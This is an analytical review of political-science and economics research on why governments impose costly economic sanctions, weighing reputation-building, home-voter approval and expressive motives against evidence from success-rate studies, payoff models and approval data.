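# Foreign reputation, home audiences and symbolic expression as explanations for sanctions that hurt the sender

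## Why governments impose sanctions that hurt themselves

An economic sanction is a government's withdrawal, or threatened withdrawal, of ordinary trade or finance from another country to achieve a political aim. The government that imposes the sanction is the sender, and the other country is the target. Sanctions range from a full embargo to a freeze on a few bank accounts or a travel ban on named officials. Senders have used them to try to end wars, stop nuclear programmes, free political prisoners and bring down governments.

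The use of sanctions has grown fast. About 600 sanctions programmes were in force in 2023, up from about 200 ten years earlier, according to *Economic Sanctions*, a survey of the research by Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024). Those figures come from the Global Sanctions Data Base, an academic catalogue of cases since 1950. Its fourth release, described in *The Global Sanctions Data Base* by Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025), lists 1,547 cases and shows the number in force rising by 31 percent in 2021, 25 percent in 2022 and 23 percent in 2023. Yalcin and colleagues warn that more cases do not mean proportionally more economic damage. Most current sanctions leave trade alone and restrict finance, travel or arms, and complete trade embargoes have almost disappeared. The United States imposed 2,223 new sanctions in 2025, 30 percent fewer than in 2024, according to *2025 Sanctions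 Year in Review*, from the company Castellum.ai, though the European Union, Britain and others expanded theirs.

Scholars have mostly doubted that sanctions change what targets do. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, almost all experts agreed that sanctions would do serious economic harm but would not get Russia to leave. Most of them still favoured severe sanctions. In *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* (1999/2000), Baldwin had already called it the basic paradox of the field that policymakers use sanctions more and more often while scholars deny their usefulness.

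The paradox of imposing sanctions that are not expected to work is sharper when they also hurt the sender's own economy through lost exports, more expensive imports or abandoned investments. Sanctions may be more likely to succeed than sceptics think, the losses may look smaller to the person who decides than to an economist, or the government may gain some other benefit.

### How often sanctions succeed

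Most of this research counts sanctions as a success if the target moved some way towards what the sender demanded and the sanctions contributed to that change. Both parts require judgement, which the best-known estimate expresses as scores. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) rated 204 episodes between 1914 and 2000 from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got the result it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiply the two scores and count 9 or more as a success. The end of apartheid in South Africa, for instance, scored 4 for the result and 3 for the sanctions' contribution, which makes 12. If a sender got everything it wanted with only minor help from sanctions, the episode would score 8 and count as a failure.

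On this scale, 70 of the 204 episodes succeeded, or 34 percent. Modest demands, such as the release of a political prisoner, succeeded about half the time (22 of 43), while attempts to disrupt a small military adventure succeeded in 4 of 19 cases. A score of 9 means only that the sender achieved part of its aim and that sanctions helped.

The political scientist Robert Pape thought the figure far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes in 115 cases claimed by an earlier edition of the same study, and accepted five. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and no more credible explanation existed. Of the other 35, he attributed 18 to force, including foreign-backed coups. He judged that in eight the target had made no meaningful concession, six were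 trade disputes or otherwise not sanctions, and three could not be determined.

Some of these disagreements are about facts. In 1925 the League of Nations got Greece to back down from a border fight with Bulgaria. Hufbauer and colleagues still give the episode the maximum score of 16, saying that the League had warned of a naval blockade and economic sanctions. According to Pape, the League's Council had rejected economic sanctions and chosen a naval demonstration instead. Others are about what caused the outcome. White-minority rule in Rhodesia ended in 1979, after fourteen years of sanctions, but by then guerrillas had also gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese arms. Pape attributes the outcome to the guerrillas and not to the sanctions.

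Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the study, replied in an exchange published in 1998 with Pape's rejoinder, *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. She said the study had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it alone. Her question seems more useful for explaining a leader's decision, because a leader wants to know how much sanctions would raise the chance of getting the policy change, given whatever other pressure is being applied. Pape's count probably understates that effect, since a sanction responsible for a third of the result counts for nothing. The 34 percent figure may overstate it, because it relies on the researchers' judgment of how much sanctions contributed and includes partial results.

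The Global Sanctions Data Base has not settled the argument over how often sanctions succeed. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022), citing the database's first version, gives a success rate of about 30 percent. The New York Times (2022) reported an estimate from the database's team that senders had completely achieved 35 percent of their goals, with a caution that any such figure involves interpretation. In the current release, the success rate depends heavily on whether unfinished cases are counted. Of the 455 cases whose stated aims include the defence of human rights, roughly 40 percent are still running, about 40 percent ended in total or partial success, 5 percent in a negotiated settlement and 15 percent in failure. The success rate for these cases is therefore about 40 percent if all are counted, or about two thirds if only finished ones are. However, the database takes its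 outcomes from public documents and the senders' own announcements, and a government that is tired of a policy has good reason to declare it a success when ending it. Felbermayr and colleagues advise caution about declarations that end sanctions after many years.

There is also a selection bias in the opposite direction. A target that is going to give in does best to do so when threatened, before it loses any trade. Of the episodes that Hufbauer and colleagues collected, 11 never went beyond a threat, and nine of those succeeded. The sample is tiny, and private threats often leave no record. But the reasoning holds, so the sanctions that governments carry out fall disproportionately on targets that have already decided to endure them. The Global Sanctions Data Base doesn't record threats, so its figures exclude whatever threats achieved.

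None of these rates includes the sender's costs. Baldwin considers this a misuse of the word "success", since nobody would apply it to sanctions that won compliance by bankrupting the sender. On this view, whether sanctions work is a separate question from whether a government should use them, and answering the second requires considering the costs and the alternatives.

### What the country pays and what the leader pays

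The cost to the sender is usually small relative to its whole economy. Hufbauer and colleagues rated this cost on a scale from 1 (a net gain) to 4 (a major loss), and the average was 2, which they describe as a trivial dislocation. In more than a quarter of the episodes with modest aims, the sender gained slightly because the sanction consisted of withholding aid. Felbermayr and colleagues, drawing on newer studies of French and German firms, also conclude that effects on senders tend to be small and short-lived. Senders are mostly bigger than their targets, and they choose when to act and which goods to cover.

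Much of the growth in sanctions doesn't raise the question of why governments would hurt themselves, because so much of it consists of measures that do the sender little economic harm. Sanctions that seriously hurt the sender are a minority, and only a handful of episodes in the book have the highest rating for loss. They include the Allied blockades of the two world wars, the Soviet Union's break with China in 1960 and the embargo on Iraq in 1990. In wartime, a government has reasons to cut off an enemy that have little to do with persuasion.

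A sanction that causes a large national loss may barely affect the leader who imposes it. Suppose a sanction costs a country of 330 million people $10 billion a year. That is about $30 per person, most of it hidden in prices, and few voters will trace it back to the president. The president could lose almost no support or standing with powerful groups.

The political damage can also be far larger than the national loss suggests if the loss falls on a few people who know whom to blame. President Carter's 1980 embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union caused a modest loss for the American economy but a serious one for grain farmers. The backlash led Congress in 1985 to limit future embargoes on farm goods to 60 days unless it voted to extend them. Hufbauer and colleagues compare such measures to a discriminatory tax, because exporters pay for them, while most foreign policy is funded from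 general revenue.

The sender cost shows whether a sanction is puzzling from the country's point of view, but whether it is puzzling from the leader's depends on how much of that cost falls on the leader.

### The leader's payoff

The political scientist Taehee Whang has put the decision into one line. Whang (2011), in *Playing to the Home Crowd?*, sets the value of doing nothing at zero and writes the payoff from imposing sanctions, with the symbols slightly simplified here, as

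U = pB − (1 − p)C + A − S

The first term is the chance of success, p, times B, the benefit if the target gives way. The second is the chance of failure times C, the cost of failing, such as the embarrassment of lifting sanctions that achieved nothing. A is the audience benefit, which is what a leader gains from being seen to impose sanctions, whatever their effect on the target. S is the sunk cost of imposing them, which the sender bears whether or not they work. The leader imposes sanctions if U is zero or more. If there is no chance of success, the condition becomes A ≥ C + S, so a leader may still gain from imposing sanctions that are certain to fail.

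Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of success is 10 percent, the benefit of success is 20, the cost of failure is 2 and the sunk cost is 6. Without the audience benefit, the payoff is 2 − 1.8 − 6 = −5.8, so a leader who goes ahead must be getting more than 5.8 from somewhere else. If the sunk cost is spread so thinly over the public that the leader feels only a quarter of it, or 1.5, the payoff rises to 2 − 1.8 − 1.5 = −1.3, which a small gain in popularity could cover.

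The dispute about success rates can go through the same sum, if one treats each average as the leader's own estimate of the odds:

| Chance of success | Payoff if the leader feels the full sunk cost | Payoff if the leader feels a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (Pape's count) | −7.0 | −2.5 |
| 10% | −5.8 | −1.3 |
| 34% (the count by Hufbauer and colleagues) | −0.5 | +4.0 |

With these numbers, a leader who believes the optimists and feels a quarter of the cost needs no further motive, but leaders who believe Pape need one even if they feel only a quarter of the cost. The right-hand column is slightly too favorable to sanctions, though, because someone who feels only a quarter of the country's losses may also feel only a quarter of its gains. If B drops from 20 to 5, the shortfall at a 10 percent chance of success goes back up from 1.3 to 2.8.

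Whang goes further and argues that for most sanctions everything except A, the audience benefit, is close to zero. Leaders hardly expect to win, they lose little if the sanctions fail, and the sender's entire trade with the target is usually worth well under 1 percent of its national income. The decision to impose sanctions then depends on the audience benefit, which Whang looks for in the approval ratings of American presidents. The simplification is reasonable for cheap sanctions, but it holds for expensive ones only if the leader does not bear the cost.

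The rival explanations of costly sanctions propose different ways to fill the gap. Under the home-voter motive, a leader imposes sanctions to gain or keep the approval of the sender's own citizens, which is the plainest reading of A. Under the reputation motive, the sender acts so that foreign governments will expect it to punish later offences. Whang allows for this motive in a footnote and includes it in A as well, but the leader gains approval soon, while a reputation for toughness belongs to the country and may bring benefits years later, under another leader. Seeking a reputation is also an instrumental use of sanctions, meaning that the sender uses them to change what some other actor does or believes, though here that actor is not the target.

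The legislative motive covers sanctions that a leader imposes because a legislature, or groups with influence in it, demands or requires them. This pressure lowers the value of doing nothing, which would otherwise be zero. If Congress can lower it to −6 for the president, a sanction worth −5.8 is the better option, and the president will sign it despite gaining nothing. A leader's own earlier threat can have the same effect through audience costs, which are what a leader loses at home by not carrying out a threat.

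Under the expressive motive, a government imposes sanctions to condemn an act, whether or not anyone's behaviour changes. Where voters reward the condemnation, this motive is included in A and looks just like the home-voter motive. A purely expressive motive needs a separate term for the value that would remain even if the sanction won no votes and deterred nobody.

Whang's equation leaves out the denial motive. A sender may want to keep certain goods or technology out of the target's hands, whether or not the target's policy changes, and the payoff then depends on whether the goods stay out. Pape separates such measures from sanctions proper, calling them economic warfare and strategic embargo, and would judge economic warfare by its effect on the target's military production. Hufbauer and colleagues exclude most narrow controls on military exports from their cases, so we can learn little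 about these controls from their success rate. Pape counts the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War as a failed sanction, because it produced no popular pressure on the German government to give in, but as successful economic warfare, because it weakened the German war effort and contributed to the defeat.

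## Costly sanctions as a message to foreign governments

A sender that imposes sanctions for the sake of its reputation may already have given up on changing the target's present policy. Its audience is the next government that considers a similar offence, whether the same target or a country that has never quarrelled with it.

Speeches are unlikely to convince a foreign government that a sender will punish future offences, because a sender with no intention of punishing anyone can make the same speech. A sanction that hurts the sender is harder to fake. Suppose, in the invented units of the opening example, that each future offence would be a loss of 20 to one sender and only 2 to another, because the second hardly minds. If a tough reputation would prevent the same number of offences for both, it is worth ten times as much to the first. The first would therefore accept some losses from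 a sanction that the second would not, and a foreign government that sees a sender accept such a loss learns which kind it is dealing with. If the sanction barely hurts the sender, both kinds will impose it and the foreign government cannot tell them apart.

The cost to the sender that makes these sanctions look irrational also makes their message believable. By the same reasoning, sanctions that cost the sender little, as most of today's do, can do little for its reputation. If the public bears the cost and the leader hardly feels it, the cost is also weak evidence of the leader's resolve, though it may show what the country will tolerate.

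The reputation motive would also explain why governments keep imposing sanctions that scholars count as failures. The political scientists Morgan and Miers wrote in 1999 that "the failure of imposed sanctions is the price senders pay" for credible threats, and Kleinberg's *Reputations in Economic Coercion* (2008) quotes this passage in support of the same argument. On this view, the sender benefits when other governments give in to its threats or never offend.

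Kleinberg's example of the opposite policy is the American treatment of China in the 1990s. After the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, Congress argued every year about whether to withdraw China's normal trade status over human rights. China did not yield, and a business group estimated that withdrawal could eliminate 100,000 American jobs. In 1994 President Clinton stopped linking trade to human rights. In 1996 the economist Rudi Dornbusch wrote that the world now assumed the United States would not back its interests.

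### Sunk costs and tied hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways a leader can use costs to make a message credible. A leader can tie hands by creating a cost that he or she bears only after failing to follow through, as a public threat does through audience costs. Or a leader can sink costs by spending money in advance, for instance on mobilising troops, that cannot be recovered whatever happens next. The idea of tying hands goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to explain how the United States could make its promises to defend distant places believable (Reiter, 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*).

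Tying hands changes what the leader will want to do later by attaching a penalty to backing down. Sinking costs doesn't change those later incentives and only reveals how much the leader already cared. If a threat works, the leader may lose nothing by having made it, whereas a leader who sinks costs incurs them whatever the outcome.

A costly sanction is mainly a sunk cost. The exports a country loses by embargoing one offender don't come back if it lets the next one off, and losing them doesn't make the next one cheaper to punish. Hand-tying often happens earlier, when a leader threatens the sanction in public. The leader then imposes it partly to avoid the audience cost of backing down. The sender pays over time and can stop paying by lifting the sanction. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2021) adds "installment costs" and "reducible costs" to Fearon's sunk costs and hand-tying,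 and at least the first term suits an embargo. A government that keeps an embargo going for five years has repeatedly decided that it is worth the money.

### What a reputation is worth

In the simplest version, the value of a reputation is

R = N × D × L

where N is the number of future challengers, D is the fall in each one's chance of offending, and L is the sender's loss from each offence. With ten challengers, a fall of 5 percentage points and a loss of 20, R is 10 × 0.05 × 20 = 10. That covers the shortfall of 5.8 in the opening example, so a leader could sensibly impose a sanction that has only a 10 percent chance of moving its target. With two challengers R is 2, and the leader needs some other reason.

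| Future challengers | Chance of offending falls by 1 point | By 2.5 points | By 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Only two of these nine values exceed 5.8.

N should include only governments that could commit a similar offence and might be tempted to. That number could range from very few for breaches of an agreement on advanced AI to many for human rights abuses. The sender's expectations also matter, and the political scientist Daniel Drezner built a theory of sanctions on how much future conflict the sender expects. If half of the ten challenges will come after the leader has left office, a leader who cares only about the present term gets 5 out of the 10 and is better off doing nothing.

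### How later targets respond

D is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody can observe an offence that a government decided not to commit. Researchers have mostly studied threats instead, asking whether targets give in more readily to senders that have carried out earlier threats.

In *Sending a Message* (2013), Peterson tested whether targets' decisions to give in to American sanction threats between 1971 and 2000 depended on what the United States had recently done to other targets that resisted. Peterson found strong evidence that targets were less likely to give in if the United States had recently backed down from a threat, and weaker evidence that they were more likely to give in if it had recently imposed sanctions.

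Kleinberg studied 275 threats, 83 percent of them made by members of the G8 group of large economies, and scored each sender on how consistently it had carried out its earlier threats against any target over any issue. A sender with the average score, 0.68, had an estimated 29 percent chance of obtaining a concession or a negotiated settlement. For a sender with a score one standard deviation higher, 0.86, the estimated chance was 38 percent.

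That is a sizeable gain, but a single sanction doesn't produce it. If the score is treated as roughly the share of defied threats that the sender carried out, a sender that has carried out 13 of 19 will move to 70 percent if it carries out the next one and to 65 percent if it backs down. On Kleinberg's estimates, that 5-point gap goes with a gap of about 2.5 points in the chance that a later threat succeeds. If D is about that size too, ten challengers give an R of 5, just short of 5.8. The comparison is loose, since giving in to a threat is different from never offending.

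By the same arithmetic, the gain from imposing the sanction depends heavily on whether the sender threatened it first. Without a threat, doing nothing would have left the sender's record at 68 percent, and imposing the sanction would have raised its later success by less than one point. The reputation motive is therefore a better explanation for carrying out a threat than for imposing costly sanctions without warning. It should also be stronger for senders with short records. A country that has carried out two of three threats rises to 75 percent if it carries out the next one and falls to 50 percent if it does not.

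Some of Kleinberg's other results don't fit the reputation explanation well. A sender's record against the target itself made no clear difference, although the target should know that record best. In trade disputes, senders with a better overall record of carrying out threats were still more successful, but those with a better record on trade threats were less successful. Kleinberg suggests that individual targets may have had too few dealings with a sender to judge it, and calls the evidence circumstantial because nobody has observed officials using a sender's record to judge its threats.

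Peterson's next study, *Taking the cue* (2014), comes closer to measuring D, because it concerns governments that nobody had threatened. It tests whether abusive regimes treated their people differently after watching the United States sanction another country over human rights. The data cover violations such as torture and political imprisonment from 1976 to 2000. Peterson estimated how the chance of a change in a government's conduct varied over time, and found that regimes could improve, or at least avoid getting worse, when they saw themselves as similar enough to the target.

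This is good evidence that sanctions can influence bystanders, but it doesn't show that the cost to the sender caused that influence. A dictator could learn from a cheap sanction that Washington now objects to torture. The cost matters only if the dictator already knew that but doubted whether Washington would do anything expensive about it.

### Whether governments judge by past conduct

Several scholars doubt that governments judge one another by past conduct. *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) summarises their work before replying to it. Jonathan Mercer argued that leaders attribute an adversary's retreat to circumstances rather than to weakness. Daryl Press studied the European crises of the 1930s and the Cold War, and found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American officials used their opponents' earlier retreats to predict what they would do. Power and the interests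 at stake explained their decisions better. Ted Hopf found that Soviet leaders inferred nothing about how the United States would act in Europe or East Asia from its conduct in peripheral regions.

If they are right, a government considering an offence will ask how much the sender trades with it and how much the sender minds this offence. An embargo the sender imposed on another country five years ago will hardly matter. Kleinberg's data give this some support. When the sender's dependence on trade with the target was one standard deviation higher, the chance that its threat succeeded fell from 29 to 22 percent. But if a target doubts a threat for this reason, the sender also has more to prove by carrying it out.

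Peterson's results fit poorly with Mercer's theory that leaders attribute an adversary's firmness to its character, but not its retreats. If the theory is right, later targets should respond to sanctions the sender imposed and not to threats it dropped, but Peterson's evidence of a response is stronger for dropped threats.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think the critics looked for evidence of reputation in the wrong place. Past conduct shapes beliefs about a state's interests, so officials who have decided that a rival doesn't care much about its colonies will talk about its interests and may never mention the episodes that persuaded them. They will also have formed that opinion before the crisis, while deciding whether to start one, so a historian who read only the records of the crisis would miss it. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, for example, its foreign minister had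 concluded from a series of cases since Suez in 1956 that Britain would make a deal rather than fight.

His most recent example was Rhodesia, where Britain had relied on sanctions instead of force. Argentina noticed the absence of force, which is awkward for anybody who hopes to build a reputation with sanctions. Kleinberg found something similar in the threat data. Senders whose military advantage over the target was one standard deviation larger succeeded 18 percent of the time instead of 29 percent. One explanation Kleinberg offers is that a strong state that threatens only sanctions reveals its reluctance to do more.

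Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested whether reputation affects the start of disputes, using 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001. They counted a state as having a bad reputation if it had yielded without using force, and assumed the effect faded to nothing over ten years. A state that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded in a decade. When they left out the country it had yielded to, the increase was still about 60 percent, so other countries seem to have noticed as well. A change of leader made no clear difference.

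Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely, while yielding over another issue had a far smaller effect on such challenges, which could be due to chance. If sanctions work the same way, punishing a coup will do little to deter a nuclear programme, and a sender hoping to deter others should count only governments that might commit a similar offence. *Taking the cue* offers similar evidence, since the regimes that responded were those that resembled the target.

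These findings about military disputes are hard to extend to sanctions, though, because a dispute's outcome reflects a state's strength as well as its resolve, while a costly sanction shows only that the sender is willing to lose money. States that yield may be challenged partly because they are weak. The result holds when each pair of countries is compared only with itself over time, but a temporary weakness could still have led a state to yield one year and invited a challenge the next. Similarly, states that had fought and won the year before faced fewer challenges, but their victories showed strength as well as resolve.

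The dispute has continued. *What American Credibility Myth?*, in War on the Rocks, defends the view that reputation matters with evidence from other fields: countries that keep their alliance commitments get better terms from later allies, and governments that make concessions to separatist rebels face more challenges. On the other side, *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016) quotes Fyodor Lukyanov, the editor of a Russian foreign policy journal, dismissing the idea that President Obama's decision not to bomb Syria in 2013 had emboldened Vladimir Putin to invade Ukraine. According to the University of Virginia, a statistical study of threats by the political scientist Todd Sechser found that following through on them brings few reputation benefits and considerable reputation costs.

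On balance, past conduct does seem to matter, though the critics are probably right that it matters much less when the next case looks different. The reputation motive is therefore most plausible where a sender faces many similar potential offenders and has already made a threat.

### Selling the cost at home

Even if a tough response to another state's misconduct sends foreign governments the intended message, it hurts people at home now, while a soft response may encourage more misconduct later. The political scientist Stefanie Walter calls this the accommodation dilemma. Her paper *Public opinion on foreign policy responses to non-cooperation* (2026) reports seven survey experiments on how voters handle it.

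Three of the experiments concerned sanctions on Russia and surveyed about 3,000 people each in Finland, Sweden and Hungary in 2022 and 2023. All participants read that Western countries had imposed heavy sanctions. One group also read that energy prices and inflation had risen as a result and that a recession was looming. Another read that lifting the sanctions too early might encourage further aggression by Russia or others, and a third read both. Participants then said whether their country should add sanctions or lift them. The other experiments applied the same design to Turkey's veto on Finnish and Swedish membership of NATO, and to British and Swiss requests for exceptions from the European Union's market rules.

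Across the seven surveys, people who read only about the costs became more willing to compromise. The warning about encouraging others had no effect by itself, but it cancelled the effect of the costs when people read both. These results hold for the roughly three quarters of respondents who thought that the other state was in the wrong and that the consequences described would be bad. In the Hungarian sanctions survey, only 40 percent met both conditions, because most people there did not mainly blame Russia for the war.

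Walter's explanation is that voters already had the long-term risk in mind, so the warning added nothing new. People who simply wanted Russia punished would also have ignored the warning. The warning did make a difference in the group that read both messages, which makes that group more informative. In an earlier version, *The Accommodation Dilemma*, Walter (2023) suggested that voters may understand Fearon's logic and value a tough stance more because it is costly. In the experiment on Switzerland, people had been toughest after reading about both kinds of cost, but the later pooled results show no such boost.

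Foreign governments can read opinion polls, and if support for the sanctions is falling at home, they may expect the sender to lift them soon and not to impose sanctions again. A leader who wants a reputation for resolve therefore has to keep defending the sanctions to the public for as long as they hurt the country.

It is also uncertain how much voters care about their country's reputation itself. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes research on leaders who back down from military threats. It attributes their loss of approval mainly to voters judging them incompetent, and much less to damage to the nation's honour. If the same holds for sanctions, a leader could lose support by dropping a threatened sanction even when no foreign government was paying attention.

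## Sanctions as a way to win approval from home voters

A leader who imposes sanctions to win approval from voters at home may benefit long before any foreign government draws a lesson from the sanctions. Voters only need to notice them and think better of the leader for imposing them.

### From an offence abroad to approval at home

The process starts with an offence that citizens hear about, such as a massacre or an invasion. *The Rally Round the Flag Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force*, a review of research on how the public reacts to international crises, finds that a president's approval can rise or fall. Much depends on how prominently the press reports the event and whether the White House makes its case. Part of the public follows opposition politicians, so the president benefits when those politicians keep quiet.

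Some citizens will then want their government to respond. In *Three Essays on the Initiation and Consequences of Economic Sanctions*, Liou (2024) tested this step with a survey experiment in the United States. Americans who read messages about a foreign government's human rights abuses became more willing to support sanctions against it. Reports of physical abuse increased support more than reports of restricted freedoms. Their main reason was that America's international standing might suffer if it did nothing, so voters who reward a leader for sanctions may themselves be thinking about the country's reputation.

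Sanctions suit a leader in this position because the alternatives look worse. *Sanctioning the Homeland*, a study of how diasporas influence American policy, quotes Hufbauer and colleagues, who say that for a president, force would be too much and a diplomatic protest too little, while sanctions provide "a satisfying theatrical display" without the costs of war. The Cato Institute (2020) makes a similar point as a criticism, arguing that sanctions can also kill people but cause less backlash at home than military force because they kill slowly and indirectly. A protest would still be cheaper than sanctions, so this reasoning works only if voters give the leader enough extra credit for sanctions to outweigh the added cost.

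In the last step, the leader gains even if the target ignores the sanctions. Whang argues that voters reward the firm stance itself. For example, two scholars wrote that many people thought President Carter's ban on Iranian oil during the hostage crisis was "more effective in bolstering the President than in bringing the release of the hostages".

But voters may come to care whether sanctions work. *How Citizens Update their Preferences on Foreign Policy* describes an experiment in Britain, Germany and the United States that told people whether sanctions in hypothetical scenarios were working. News of success raised support moderately, while news of failure cut it significantly. A leader might therefore gain approval when announcing sanctions and lose it once they visibly fail, but still benefit if an election falls in between.

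### What happened to presidents' approval

Whang matched 168 American sanctions with 624 monthly Gallup approval ratings from January 1948 to December 1999. The sanctions fell in 130 of those months. Low approval might also lead a president to impose sanctions, so Whang built two models to deal with causation running both ways.

In the first model, approval in one month can affect whether presidents impose sanctions in the next, and the sanctions can then change approval in the month after that. Sanctions raised approval by 1.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.9. Starting a crisis more serious than sanctions raised it by 4.0 points. In the second model, presidents impose sanctions partly because they expect approval to rise, and the estimated gain is 3.3 points. Leaving out sanctions that Congress initiated hardly changed the results.

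The larger figure is hard to believe, and the estimate of 1.2 points is more credible. The larger figure would mean that sanctions raise approval slightly more than a more serious crisis does, which adds 3.2 points in the same model. Whang's illustration also has approval rising by 2.0 points in a month without sanctions and 5.3 points with them, yet the average monthly change in the data was only 0.02. One likely reason for the high estimate is that the second model replaces actual sanctions with a prediction of when presidents would impose them. That prediction is based partly on the time since the last sanctions, so the estimate depends on the assumption that this time has no other connection with approval.

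Webb (2018), in *Power Politics or Public Pandering?*, compared three claims about sanctions: that they are popular because they look strong, unpopular because they hurt the economy, or neither because the public knows little about foreign affairs. Webb used vector autoregression, a method in which each of several measures can depend on earlier values of the others. The three claims imply different assumptions about which measures can affect each other immediately, and Webb tested these assumptions against one another. Webb found that sanctions moderately reduced approval, whatever their purpose or target.

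The study covered sanctions from 1978 to 2005, according to an article from Webb's university by Diepenbrock (2017), *Using economic sanctions does not boost a president's approval rating, study finds*. In the article, Webb suggested that the public pays little attention to most sanctions and mainly notices the possible economic harm at home. Webb also thought the political damage was too small to stop a president who believed sanctions were in the national interest.

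In *Coercion in the Liberal Order*, the political scientist Dawid Walentek set out a third approach, a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in approval when a president imposes sanctions with the change when the president does not. It combines Gallup's monthly ratings with TIES, a database of threatened and imposed sanctions. Walentek reported the results in *Experience Open to Interpretation* (2023), which found no evidence that presidents became more popular after imposing sanctions, or less popular after threatening them without imposing them. However, presidents were more likely to carry out a threat after a spell of low approval. Walentek concluded that presidents do play to the home crowd, "but the crowd is indifferent".

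| Study | Approach | Approval after sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Whang, first model | Presidents respond to past approval | Up 1.2 points |
| Whang, second model | Presidents respond to expected approval | Up 3.3 points |
| Webb | Approval and sanctions as one system | Moderately down |
| Walentek | Months with sanctions against months without | No evidence of a gain |

### Why the studies disagree

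The difference in years probably explains only part of the disagreement. Whang's data start thirty years before Webb's, but 118 of Whang's 168 sanctions came under Carter or later presidents, so the two studies overlap heavily. Webb's extra years include George W. Bush's presidency up to 2005. Bush's approval rose sharply after the September 2001 attacks and then fell for years, which could make sanctions imposed while it was falling look unpopular.

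The choice of starting point may matter more. The 2024 version of *Experience Open to Interpretation* uses an event study, which tracks approval in the months before and after sanctions, and finds that approval was already lower before presidents imposed them. Suppose approval is 52 percent three months before sanctions, 50 percent the month before and 51.2 percent the month after. A researcher would report a gain of 1.2 points when starting from the month before sanctions, but a loss of 0.8 points when starting from three months before.

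Low approval also tends to recover on its own. On Whang's estimates, a president 15 points below the average would regain about 1.2 points in the following month without sanctions, which is as much as sanctions are estimated to add. Whang's first model allows for this recovery, but only at a single fixed rate. If approval recovers faster after the kind of brief dip that comes before sanctions, the estimated effect of sanctions will include some of that recovery.

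Another problem is that Whang holds inflation and unemployment constant. That makes sense for excluding economic trouble unrelated to sanctions, but it also excludes any approval the president loses because sanctions raised prices or unemployment. If Webb is right that this harm is what voters notice, Whang has left out part of the effect. The omission can't explain much of the gap, though, since most American sanctions are far too small to change national inflation.

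In all of these studies, it is also hard to separate the effect of the sanctions from the effect of the offence that prompted them. Americans might well have rallied behind Carter over the hostages without any ban on Iranian oil. An offence that makes the president look weak could also lower approval and lead to sanctions a few weeks later, and the sanctions would then seem to have caused the drop.

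The average reward is therefore probably close to zero. Even Whang's 1.2 points would be hard for a president to notice, because approval typically moved by about 4 points from month to month. The effect may have shrunk since then, as American voters have become more divided. In WashU's *How polarization limits power of public opposition* (2026), the political scientist Dino Christenson says that even an unpopular intervention in Venezuela is unlikely to have a lasting effect on President Trump's approval.

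Voters can also support sanctions without giving the president any credit. According to the Cook Political Report, an ABC/Post poll found that 67 percent of Americans supported sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, but President Biden didn't seem to benefit from organising them. In the same poll, support fell to 51 percent if the sanctions meant higher energy prices.

### Cheap sanctions and expensive ones

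Whang treats the sender's cost as close to zero, so the theory as tested explains only sanctions that cost the sender little. Whang also counts every month with sanctions the same way, whether the president cut aid to a small country or stopped grain sales to the Soviet Union.

Whang's estimates give a rough idea of how much a sanction could raise prices before the loss of approval outweighed the gain. In the first model, each extra percentage point of inflation in a month goes with a fall of 1.7 points in approval. A sanction that raised consumer prices by about 0.7 percent would cancel the gain of 1.2 points. In the second model, where both effects are larger, it would take a price rise of about 1.2 percent. These figures are only a guide, because voters might forgive a price rise in a cause they believe in, or resent it more because they know who caused it. But they suggest that the gain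 in approval, if it exists, is too small to offset a serious national loss that voters notice.

The approval data can't test this directly, because expensive sanctions are so rare. If 12 of Whang's 130 months contained a sanction that seriously hurt the American economy, ordinary ups and downs in approval would leave a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way on the average effect, twice the gain Whang found. A national average could also hide anger among the people the sanctions hurt most. According to *Do Sanctions Backfire?* (2026), a study of what supporting Ukraine has cost the countries that imposed sanctions on Russia, a sender's economy as a whole can hold up while particular groups lose heavily.

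Trade wars provide some indirect evidence, since a government that imposes tariffs also accepts losses at home to get tough with foreigners. In the Niskanen Center's *How the 1st Term Trade War Hurt Trump*, a researcher reports that announcing the first-term trade war reduced Trump's approval at once, before the trade war had hurt anyone economically. Looking tough didn't protect his approval, though voters may be less patient with tariffs than with sanctions because tariffs rarely punish an offence that has outraged the public.

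### Presidents in trouble at home

A small average reward might still tempt a leader who badly needs one. According to the diversionary theory of war, leaders start foreign disputes to distract voters from problems at home. Attia (2024), in *Divert when it does not hurt*, applies this theory to a new dataset of American sanctions from 1989 to 2015. She measures trouble at home by the unemployment rate and how weak the president's party is in Congress. Presidents were more likely to impose sanctions when unemployment was high and their party was weak. They then chose sanctions that did little harm to the American economy.

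In *Biased Coercion*, Attia (2023) argues that a president with a strong party can respond to unemployment with legislation, while one who can't get economic measures through Congress may turn to sanctions to show competence and leadership. Such a president would have little reason to choose a sanction that put more Americans out of work.

This finding is stronger evidence about costly sanctions than the approval studies because it concerns what presidents choose. It counts against the idea that they impose such sanctions to win approval at home. Pressure from home seems to make presidents impose sanctions more often but avoid expensive ones. An embargo that damages the sender's economy is therefore less likely to be a bid for votes than a travel ban on a few officials.

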